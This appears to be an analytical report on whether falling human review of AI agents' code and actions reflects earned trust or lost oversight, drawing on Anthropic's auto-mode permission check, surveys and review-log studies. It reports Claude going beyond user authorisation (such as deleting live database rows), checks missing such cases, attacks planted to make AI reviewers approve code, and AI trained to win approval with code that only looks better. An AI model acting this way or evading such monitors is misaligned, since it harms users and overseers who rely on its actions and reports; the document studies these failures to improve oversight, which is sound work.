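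Complex work isn't always risky, though. Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar actions for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. We would see roughly this pattern if people reserved close supervision for risky work, but also if few customers had yet built agents for such work. Anthropic expects these riskier uses to become more common.

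A later figure suggests that people choose what to review closely. According to Vonk, Anthropic reported in August that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but approve 97% of individual permission requests. A plan can set the direction of many later actions, so it makes sense to spend limited attention on it. But users may also reject a plan without having found a mistake, because they want something different.

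Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits from a finding that customers can safely supervise the product with fewer approvals. The company published many of the caveats that weaken its own interpretation, but surveys by people who don't sell the product are useful here. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 70% said they paid more attention when a task was important or risky. But 40% said they sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring.

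For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and tested whether those who gave agents more autonomy compensated with closer review of actions or more safeguards. They found no sign of this. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy in a given activity more often approved actions without close review, and none of 110 comparisons linked autonomy with the use of safeguards. For six of the seven types of action, developers working on systems where failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were more likely than others to approve actions without close review.

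Respondents gave agents high autonomy more often in testing (53%) than in planning (34%), which fits the argument. But differences between developers explained 27.6% of the overall variation in autonomy, and differences between activities explained only 2.1%. An agent's autonomy seems to depend more on who is using it than on what it is doing. Some of the remaining 70% could come from individual developers sensibly adjusting autonomy to what they know about their own projects.

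The survey is also compatible with Anthropic's reading. About 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and Wu and colleagues suggest that developers may have shifted their attention from approving actions to monitoring them. They propose this as a hypothesis for future studies. Their data are self-reports from a single point in time. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be reasonable.

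Watching an agent helps only if people can still question its choices. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports an Anthropic experiment from October 2026 in which 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional farm programme. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers randomly picked one of two reasonable options for the agent to favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if its advice had no influence. When they had already stated a preference and the agent argued for the other option, they switched in 60% of cases. Following the agent wasn't an error, since both options were defensible, but the analysts' experience did little to keep their choices independent of it.

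## The case that people are losing the ability to judge the work

The analysts who followed Claude's choice of method had plenty of experience and still examined its work. Critics of the lower review rate think this influence is part of a wider decline, which can happen even when everyone involved behaves sensibly and the AI's work is good. People pay less attention as a machine improves, and the amount of work grows beyond what they have time to review. Organisations take each success as a sign that they were being too careful, and reviewers who no longer do the work themselves forget how to do it.

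### Attention falls as the machine improves

A person who can either check a machine's advice or follow it has less reason to check as the advice gets better. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a simple model to show how this can make final decisions worse. In the model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good enough for a job, with help from a machine. Studying the application carefully always gives the right answer but takes effort. If a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort subtracts 0.1, careful study is worthwhile only when the recruiter would otherwise be less than 90% sure.

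Suppose the machine's advice leaves the recruiter 88% sure, so they study the application themselves and get the answer right. A better machine leaves the recruiter 92% sure, so they follow its advice without studying the application and are wrong 8% of the time. This is reasonable from the recruiter's point of view, but an employer who loses far more from a bad hire than the recruiter does would want them to keep checking.

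Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They judged only the candidates' mathematical ability, which he knew from an international test of adult skills. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and he told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the other 32 counted towards a bonus of up to $20.

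For each AI, the table shows the average for recruiters without AI plus that AI's estimated effect. The last column combines whether a decision was right with how confident the recruiter was in it.

| AI's accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Time per application | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% | 7.1 |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% | 7.4 |
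| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% | 7.2 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% | 7.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, and did at least as well with a worse tool. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference in scores out of 10 is borderline, with p-values of 0.05 and 0.06 depending on the analysis. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI. The difference in time therefore seems to come more from the weaker AI making recruiters look harder than from the better AI reducing their effort.

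Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same results. Recruiters using the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its advice, but they overrode it too often and were right only about 74% of the time. He would therefore remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. He also points out that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI, one saying it had performed "well" in earlier tests and the other "very well", and the wording may have mattered more than the accuracy.

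In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School asked what an employer would have to pay to keep people checking an AI's work. When the AI is rarely wrong, checking rarely changes the result, so the employer has to offer a very large reward for good results to make checking worthwhile. Bastani and Cachon call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*.

Suppose an employer can't see how carefully reviewers read, so it pays them a bonus for each correct output. Careful reading catches 80% of errors and takes effort that the reviewer values at $2 per output. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, careful reading raises the chance of a correct output by 4 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $50 to make careful reading worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, careful reading raises the chance by only 0.4 points, so the bonus must be at least $500. The employer has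 to pay this bonus for almost every output, because almost every output is correct.

On 10,000 outputs, that comes to about $5 million to catch 40 errors. If an error costs $2,000, catching them saves $80,000. Careful review is worth doing, because the reviewers' effort costs them only $20,000, but an employer who paid for it this way would lose about $4.9 million.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that as the AI's error rate approaches zero, the payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit. This holds for every scheme based only on whether outputs are correct, however complicated, including those with random spot checks. Their model doesn't allow the employer to fine reviewers, and it leaves out professional pride and the fear of blame. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's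 research, warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention, but whether they do depends on the people and the profession.

Employers can also keep reviewers reading carefully by paying them to catch planted errors. If an employer plants errors in 5% of outputs and pays $50 for each one caught, careful reading earns the reviewer an average of $2 per output, however reliable the AI is. This costs the employer $20,000 over 10,000 outputs. Yin and colleagues show that such a scheme can sustain effort at a finite cost, provided reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. According to Wharton, oversight also costs less when people can predict where the AI will fail, which defenders of selective review say experienced users can do.

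### More work than people can read

Even motivated reviewers have limited time. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that proper review is possible only while the number of outputs, multiplied by the time each takes to review, stays within the time available. Beyond that point, reviewers have to leave some outputs unread or read each one less thoroughly. Review then becomes nominal, meaning that people still approve the work but no longer examine it closely enough to find most of its problems.

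If the workload grows by a constant percentage each year, hiring only delays this. Suppose a team starts with *s* times the reviewing time it needs, its workload grows at a rate *g* and it hires nobody. It runs out of time after

ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years.

If the team has twice the time it needs and its workload grows 30% a year, it can keep up for 2.6 years. Doubling the number of reviewers adds another 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the workload adds only 11.4. Steady hiring helps a little more, but the workload still outgrows what the team can review unless the number of reviewers grows at the same percentage rate.

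A more accurate AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. If the error rate halves while the number of outputs triples, and reviewers catch the same share of errors as before, 50% more errors escape. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share, because each would have more to read. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

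Naito writes about institutions such as patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone can submit work and no machine can establish whether it is correct. A software company has more control, because it can slow down its own agents and run automated tests. The company that He and colleagues studied had set out to double its pull requests, so much of its overload resulted from its own target. Naito also describes the limit as an uncalibrated hypothesis. Nobody has measured how close most organisations are to it, but pull requests per reviewer doubled at that company, which shows how quickly an organisation can move towards it.

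### Success as a reason to cut margins

An organisation that has had no failures may conclude that it spends too much on preventing them. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *CHALLENGER*, describe a process of *fine-tuning*, in which engineers and managers come to expect success after repeated successes and adjust the system accordingly. These adjustments make failure more likely, and they continue until something serious goes wrong.

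Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, on the 25th shuttle mission, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and the rockets' manufacturer had come to accept damage to these rings, a process she called the *normalisation of deviance*.

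The engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. When they found damage after an early flight, they analysed it and concluded that a ring could lose that much material and still seal the joint. Later flights came back with further damage, and the engineers widened the range they considered acceptable. On Vaughan's account, people were following the rules and believed the risk was acceptable. The evening before the launch, with unusually cold weather forecast, engineers at the manufacturer argued for a delay. They couldn't prove that the cold would make the rings fail, and their managers overruled them.

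NASA had drawn a similar lesson from the Apollo programme. Its analysts had predicted many astronaut deaths, and NASA dropped the analysis because it could have damaged the programme. The Moon landings then seemed to show that the analysts had been too pessimistic.

A software team can reason the same way. It halves its review rate, sees no rise in incidents that month, concludes that the missing reviews were unnecessary, and halves the rate again. But if a typical security hole takes six months to come to light, the team could make six cuts before the effects of the first one appear. If it started by reviewing all of its AI's work, it would by then be reviewing only 1.6%.

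Success can also be good evidence, and some safety margins are too wide. We study Challenger because it failed, and few people write books about margins that engineers trimmed without harm. NASA's engineers also had physical warnings, the damaged rings. A team whose AI code has caused no trouble may have had no warning to explain away, so its confidence could be justified. Vaughan's account is more worrying for a team that keeps finding faults in unreviewed code and deciding that this many is normal.

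### Skill without practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a gradual loss of skill among people who supervise automated industrial plants and must take over when something goes wrong. Once the machine does the work, they stop practising it. After a long time watching the machine, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one, yet has to take over when conditions are unusual and demand more skill than normal.

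The same applies to knowledge. People recall what they use often, and Bainbridge argues that they learn how a process behaves only by working with it and seeing the results. The first supervisors of an automated plant could draw on their experience of running it by hand, but their successors would never have had that experience. Likewise, senior engineers who now review AI-written code learned to judge code by writing it. If junior engineers write very little, a company could have good reviewers for years without training anyone to replace them.

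Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Some came to the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An engineer who reviews a change to code they haven't touched for months lacks this current knowledge of the code, even if they are as skilled as ever.

A company can't make up for this just by ordering people to supervise. Bainbridge notes that some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring a signature on every AI-written change could have the same result. She also doubts that people can check in real time a machine that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. They can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable.

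Code reviewers have some advantages over plant operators. They can usually stop to think, run the code or ask a colleague, and judging work can require less skill than producing it. Reviewing is also practice, although reviewers get less of it as the review rate falls. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. A manager who sees the system succeed month after month is unlikely to want to pay for that training.

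Unlike distraction or overload, lost skill makes reviewers less able to judge the work, so a lighter workload or a better bonus would not be enough to restore their judgment. Researchers have begun to measure how much skill people lose when they use AI, and this part of the case depends on what they find.

### How the decline can look like an improvement

The four causes can reinforce one another. Reviewers who are busy or inattentive find fewer errors, so the team concludes that the AI has improved, reviews less of its work, and gives reviewers more to do. With less practice and lower expectations of finding errors, reviewers miss more of those that remain, and the next month the AI seems to have improved again.

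In the table, the AI produces 10,000 outputs at each stage, and 500 of them (5%) are wrong. People review a random sample of the outputs, and both the review rate and the detection rate halve from one stage to the next.

| Review rate | Detection rate | Errors found | Errors found per output reviewed | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 400 | 4% | 100 |
| 50% | 40% | 100 | 2% | 400 |
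| 25% | 20% | 25 | 1% | 475 |
| 12.5% | 10% | about 6 | 0.5% | about 494 |

The share of reviewed outputs in which people find an error falls by seven-eighths, as the team would hope if the AI were improving, but the number of escaped errors rises almost fivefold. Most of the harm comes early. The first step adds 300 escaped errors and the last adds only about 19, so by the time the figures look really good, the team has already lost most of its protection.

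If the detection rate had stayed at 80%, cutting the review rate to 12.5% would still have let 450 errors escape. The drop in detection therefore adds only 44 escaped errors at the last stage, but it also keeps the team from noticing the other 450. Had reviewers still caught 80% of errors, they would have kept finding an error in 4% of the outputs they read, and the team would have known that the AI was no better than before.

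The checking rule then also leads the team to review less. If each error costs $2,000, the average review saves $80 at the first stage, $40 at the second, $20 at the third and $10 at the last. If a review costs $20, it costs more than it saves at the last stage, and a manager who applied the rule would end review altogether.

The detection rate doesn't have to fall when the review rate does. Reviewers with half as many outputs to read could spend twice as long on each. If this raised their detection rate from 80% to 90%, they would find errors in 4.5% of the outputs they read, up from 4%, although 275 errors would still go undetected. This is closer to what defenders of selective review have in mind, especially if reviewers also pick the outputs most likely to be wrong.

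Failures in use could also break the loop. If one in 20 escaped errors soon caused a visible failure, the company would see 5 failures at the first stage, 20 at the second and about 25 at the last. A manager who kept count would know something was wrong, whatever the reviewers reported.

### Why people might not notice

Counting failures works only if people recognise them and connect them with the missing reviews. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a reason to doubt that they always will in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Developers can train AI systems to do well on what people can measure, but much of what people want is hard to measure. In one of his examples, a system could reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime.

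Code review has the same weakness. If developers train an AI to produce work that reviewers approve, it will get better at winning approval, partly by writing better code and partly by writing code that only looks better. The remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers and tests are worst at catching. Approval rates then rise, and a team that judges its oversight by them will think the oversight is working. In Christiano's scenario, this happens across a whole society. People grow richer for a while, well-informed people disagree about whether things are going well, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

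*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* compares this scenario with the economics of delegation, the field of Bastani and Cachon's model. It concludes that the two are compatible, but that the economics can't be used to judge how plausible Christiano's largest losses are, because they arise outside the relationship between the person who delegates and the agent. The contracting paradox is a reason to expect inattentive reviewers, but not evidence for Christiano's much larger forecast.

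*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to do the work. As AI systems replace workers, this dependence weakens, and competition puts pressure on any organisation that keeps people in place. Each replacement makes sense by itself, so people can lose their influence without anyone deciding to take it away. A company that cuts code review to keep up with a rival is a small example. Its engineers also learn less about the product, so they are less able to notice if it deteriorates.

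Neither source measures how well reviewers find errors, and both describe changes that could take years. Some failures are also obvious even to people who don't understand the system. If a faulty change takes a website offline, for example, customers complain within minutes. The argument is stronger for work whose faults are slow to appear or open to dispute, such as security, scientific research and policy advice.

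### From possible causes to actual ones

Defenders of the lower review rate can accept that each of the four mechanisms could make reviewers worse at judging AI work, yet deny that they explain a particular decline. A team can be busy, confident and out of practice and still find most of the errors in the work it is given.

Records from the software company that He and colleagues studied suggest overload more than growing trust in the AI. But the fall in written comments would fit either a loss of skill or a lack of time, and the records contain no test that would distinguish the two.

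The mechanisms also rest on different assumptions about the AI. In Dell'Acqua's model, people check less because the AI has become more accurate, while in the feedback loop it hasn't. If the AI's error rate had fallen from 5% to 0.5%, only about 49 errors would escape at the last stage of the loop, even with people reviewing just 12.5% of outputs and catching a tenth of the errors in them. That is half as many as escaped at the start, when capable reviewers checked every output.

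Critics can answer that the loop only requires people to believe the AI has improved, and that finding fewer errors gives them a reason to believe it. They can also argue against waiting for proof, because a team that has stopped reviewing collects little evidence about its own mistakes, and lost skill takes a long time to rebuild. This is a good reason to test reviewers early. But showing that a particular team has lost its ability requires giving it errors to find and enough time to find them.

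## The case for replacing human review with machine checks

If reviewers miss most of the errors in AI work, a company can help them find more or stop depending on them. Supporters of machine checks argue that human reading was often a weak check, so its decline is no loss if something else catches more errors. Tests run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. Monitors watch an agent's actions and can block dangerous ones. AI reviewers read a change and comment on it. On this view, a falling review rate matters only if more errors get past all the checks combined.

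### What "The End of Code Review" argues

In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), Monperrus takes this argument furthest, claiming that AI agents can now serve every purpose of code review at least as well as people, and more cheaply. The paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiments.

Monperrus says agents can find defects by tracing how data moves through a program, consulting all of its tests and reading every change with the same care at any hour. He says they can also enforce style beyond the formatting that simpler tools already handle, and search for known security weaknesses more systematically than a busy developer. In his view, they can spread knowledge by writing explanations and updating documentation whenever a change merges. He also lists keeping colleagues aware of changes to the code as a purpose of review, but doesn't separately argue that agents can do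 this.

He thinks human review of AI-written code gives false assurance. An AI can write hundreds of plausible lines that contain a subtle mistake, and a reviewer who sees tidy code and passing tests will tend to approve it.

His main evidence that agents are capable enough is SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source projects. Early systems solved about 2% of them, and the best now solve more than 80%. But people had already reported these problems, and a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported. His evidence on review itself comes from studies from 2022 and 2023, one of which found AI comments comparable to those of trained people on a significant fraction of its examples. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the studies may understate their abilities, but the studies don't show that agents catch the errors people catch.

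As evidence against human reviewers, Monperrus cites a 2015 Microsoft paper which concluded that reviews rarely find deep bugs, and that their main value lies in sharing knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain. If so, a company that replaces its reviewers with a better bug-finder loses the main benefit of having them. He accepts that colleagues would have fewer informal conversations about the code, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

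### What a person adds after a machine has checked

Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, according to research Monperrus cites, and authors often wait more than a day for comments. He argues that as machine checks improve, they leave fewer errors for a person to find, while the person's time costs as much as before.

The checking rule can express this. If a machine first catches a share *m* of the errors, human review is worth doing when

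p × (1 − m) × d × L > c

where *d* is now the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose again that 5% of outputs contain an error, reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, an error costs $2,000 and a review costs $20. Without a machine check, a human review saves $80 on average. If a machine has already caught 80% of the errors, the review saves only $16 and no longer pays.

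If an error would cost $200,000, the same review still saves $1,600. This fits Monperrus's exceptions, which keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. His position is closer to selective review than his paper's title suggests. But he would also let agents decide when to call a person in, and an agent that is confidently wrong won't do so.

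In this example, human review costs more than it saves once the machine catches more than 75% of errors. A company that believes its machine catches 80% when it catches only 50% will drop reviews that would have saved $40 each. Monperrus says human review is already no longer worth its cost for routine changes, but he doesn't estimate the share of errors that agents catch.

### Rules that people cannot carry out

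Green (2021), a policy scholar, criticised rules that require people to oversee government algorithms. He examined 41 such policies and found that people are unable to do the oversight the policies expect. He also found that the policies make faulty systems look legitimate, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports him making a similar point about Gmail account bans, where human overseers have many cases and little time.

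Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work, and win public approval before it starts. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the people and trust the algorithm. By his standard, a company that replaces reviewers with a machine check should first have evidence that the check works.

### Anthropic's automated permission check

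Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's automated check with manual approval, using sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how much harm Claude had done and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. In a separate trial, paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, far fewer than the automated check did.

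The comparison of flagged sessions is weaker than it looks because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 4,000 of the automatic ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 96 automatic ones would have involved serious harm, so auto mode would have done worse overall despite its lower percentage. Different numbers could make auto mode look even better than the percentages suggest, but Anthropic didn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Auto mode was also optional at the time, and people with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

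If the model used as the grader misses the same kinds of harm as the check, it won't count some of what got past the check, and the 2.4% will be too low. Anthropic is also reporting on its own product, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

In March 2026, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what its user had authorised. It missed about 9 of them (17%). Because the sample was small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions.

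Anthropic wrote in March that the machine check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action. In August it still recommended human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. The evidence suggests that the check does better than a typical user who approves nearly everything, but doesn't show how it compares with an attentive expert.

The check is also narrower than code review. It looks for actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's own systems, so a change with an ordinary bug can pass. Anthropic says business users in auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which could give code reviewers more to read.

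### How AI reviewers compare with people

AI tools already do much of the code review in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that, among agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, AI tools alone had reviewed 58.8%, people alone 10.1%, and both 31.1%. People may have checked some of these pull requests without leaving a record.

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared the outcomes of AI-written pull requests by who had reviewed them. Projects merged 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on, but 45.2% of the 281 that only AI tools had commented on. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people rather than replace them. They caution that correlation does not imply causation, but say that AI comments with little useful content contribute substantially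 to pull requests being abandoned. They measured how useful the AI comments were only in abandoned pull requests, so the comments on merged ones may have been just as poor.

Merge rates are a poor measure of review quality, because a reviewer who finds more serious faults should lower them. Maintainers may also choose to review changes they already want. Some of the AI reviewers were security scanners that don't attempt a general review. One of them had commented on 36 of the 98 pull requests that projects closed without merging after AI-only review.

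*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code changes that people suggested and 16.6% of those that AI tools suggested. However, the AI tools made so many more suggestions that developers adopted about as many from them (roughly 14,600) as from people (14,500). Among the adopted suggestions, about 5,500 from AI tools and 330 from people fixed defects.

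These figures support Monperrus's claim that machines can find defects in large numbers. But they probably exaggerate the machines' lead, because they omit defects that people describe in words and leave the author to fix. Developers also adopted just one in six AI suggestions, and those they adopted tended to increase the code's size and complexity more than people's suggestions did.

False alarms matter more when an agent acts on them without a person checking them first. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) had two AI models, Haiku and Sonnet, repair pull requests with and without a review from GitHub's Copilot. The review did not significantly change how often they repaired defective changes. On five pull requests without defects, each model edited the code in response to Copilot's comments in 12 of 15 runs. The experiment covered only 30 pull requests and one AI reviewer, so a better reviewer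 might have helped.

### Whether writer and checker make the same mistakes

Monperrus acknowledges that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code. He suggests running several reviewers, possibly based on different models, and accepting a change only if they all agree.

How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of 500 errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4%, and 20 errors escape. If they miss exactly the same errors, 100 escape, as they would with a single reviewer. In general, the share that both miss is

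q² + r × q × (1 − q)

where *q* is each reviewer's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%, so 60 errors escape.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that using a model to review code from another model in the same family is close to the worst case, because the two share their design, training data and reward signal. It adds that an AI reviewer with no separate statement of what the code should do can only check the code against itself. This is a reason to prefer tests that someone has written from the requirements over AI review. If the same agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both.

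Experiments suggest that repeated AI review can still be useful. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), when the same model did two reviews, only 52.2% of their combined findings appeared in both, so the second review raised new points. This overlap doesn't measure how many errors both reviews missed. The same paper cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models had more correlated errors. If this holds for code, using different models will help less as models improve.

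Models can also be worse at correcting their own work than someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that they often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from outside. It measured an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) notes that this figure came from 14 open-source models without special training in reasoning. The figure for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 was 41.4%, and newer models may do better. *Cross-Context Review* proposes having the model review its work in a new session, where the work looks like someone else's. This could remove the blind spot, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

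Agents review their own code in practice. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the same agent had written the code. In the CodeRabbit-sponsored LeadDev survey that Kerner reported, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those agents had written. CodeRabbit sells code review tools.

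### Who measures the checker

To learn how many errors a machine check misses, someone has to find those errors by other means. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it had been flagged afterwards. Overreach that nobody noticed was not in the test, so the true miss rate could be higher than 17%. If employees stop reading requests, they will refuse fewer, and the company will have fewer real cases to test the next version on.

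Outside testers can fill part of this gap. Apollo Research tried synthetic attacks on auto mode's check and kept some of them secret so Anthropic couldn't adjust the check to them. After Anthropic's improvements, the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. This is better evidence than a company's own tests on familiar cases, although synthetic attacks can't show how often the check fails in ordinary use.

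Many companies seem to measure much less. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked defects that reached production, and 24% said they tracked no code review measures. About three-quarters said a person always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged. This checking reveals false alarms but not errors the tool missed.

According to its chief executive, CodeRabbit's own practice is more careful. Most of its low-risk changes go out without human review, but the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If someone ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews their work until their record improves.

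### Who takes over when the checker fails

Monperrus expects developers to specify what agents should build, judge the results at a higher level, and step in when an agent is uncertain or the stakes are high. The plant operators Bainbridge described had much the same job and lost the practice they needed to do it. Auto mode also hands control back to the user if the check keeps blocking Claude's actions, so people face difficult cases without practice on easy ones. But approving routine commands may never have been useful practice, since the paid testers caught few of the dangerous ones.

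Code review probably teaches people more. According to Zhong and colleagues, attempts to understand the code made up 31% of people's comments on human-written code and 17% of those on agent-written code, while AI reviewers hardly ever made such comments. In the LeadDev survey, only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the wider system. If people also stop reading the code, they will need another way to learn how it works.

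A faulty machine check can also do wider damage than a faulty human reviewer, because a weakness in a widely used AI reviewer affects every team that relies on it, while one tired engineer lets through a few bad changes. Monperrus notes that an attacker could hide instructions in code to make an AI reviewer approve it, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

Supporters could reply that a company can replace a failing checker with a better one instead of having people take over. But to know which checker is better, the company has to test both on work whose errors it already knows. For a new kind of work, someone has to find those errors first, without relying on either checker.

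## What records of approvals and reviews can show

Most of the evidence about declining review comes from logs of who reviewed a change, what they wrote and whether they approved it. These logs can show why review declined only if earned trust and lost attention leave different records.

### Approval that rises with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* is the most direct attempt to find the cause. It covers 11,429 reviews of changes written by AI agents in open-source projects, made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who each reviewed ten or more such changes. It sorts the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had with such changes. Approvals made up 27.9% of reviews in the least experienced group and 42.4% in the most experienced, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

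Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code (0.79 per review, down from 1.01). The median time from opening a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 hours in the first half of people's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. Between the two halves, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

The study checked several other explanations. Reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agent-written ones rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Smaller changes might have been easier to approve, but the agents' changes had not become smaller. The study also fitted a separate statistical model to each of 343 reviewers to distinguish the effect of experience from that of the calendar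 date, and found that experience predicted approval and the date hardly did.

That leaves three explanations: reviewers may have adjusted their trust to good evidence, given in to a growing workload, or become habituated, meaning that they inspected less out of habit after many good experiences. The study favours habituation, combined with workload, because people whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points also wrote about half a comment less per review, while people whose rate stayed steady did not write fewer. It argues that a reviewer who had merely learned that the work was reliable would approve more but inspect as closely as before.

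### Why better code could leave the same records

This last step is the weakest part of the argument, because a rational reviewer would also spend less effort on work that had proved reliable. Suppose a quick read catches 50% of errors, a careful read catches 80% and costs $20 more, and an error costs $2,000. If 5% of changes contain an error, careful reading saves an extra $30 per change (0.05 × 0.3 × $2,000), which is more than the added $20. If only 2% contain an error, it saves $12, and a quick read is the better choice. Effort would fall and approval would rise, as they did in the study. Moray argued about complacency that showing people check too little requires working out how much they should check.

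Comments can also become rarer when reviewers put in the same effort. A reviewer who reads every line as closely as before will find less to comment on if the agent makes fewer mistakes. Many comments aren't criticism of the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, which used the same collection of pull requests, found that 28% of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check. In projects with both agent-written and human-written changes, such instructions made up less than 2% of comments on the human-written changes.

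The finding about experience is harder to interpret when reviewers also instruct the agent, because practice may teach them which tasks to give it and how to describe them. The code would then improve as they gain experience, regardless of the date. Experience and date are also hard to separate within one person's record, because both only increase and the typical reviewer in the study had just 17 reviews.

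The comparison with human-written changes rules out general leniency but not better agents, because reviewers would produce the same gap if they noticed that agents were improving and their colleagues weren't. Reviewers who worked with several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by roughly 9 to 10 percentage points each. This could reflect a habit that people carry from one agent to another, or an improvement in all three agents, which received updates during 2025. The finding also rests on only 75 pairings of a reviewer with an agent.

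The approval rate also depends on how often reviewers comment. The study calculated it as the share of reviews marked as approvals, and most of the other reviews were only comments, not requests for changes. One pull request can receive several reviews, so a reviewer who comments three times on each change before approving it has an approval rate of 25%, while one who comments once before approving has a rate of 50%, although both accept every change. Part of the link between rising approval and falling comments may therefore come from how the rate is calculated.

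The longer wait doesn't measure attention either. After a change sat in a queue for 13 hours, a reviewer may have read it for two minutes or an hour. The study suggests that people spent more time away from the change and less time inspecting it, but it had no data on inspection time.

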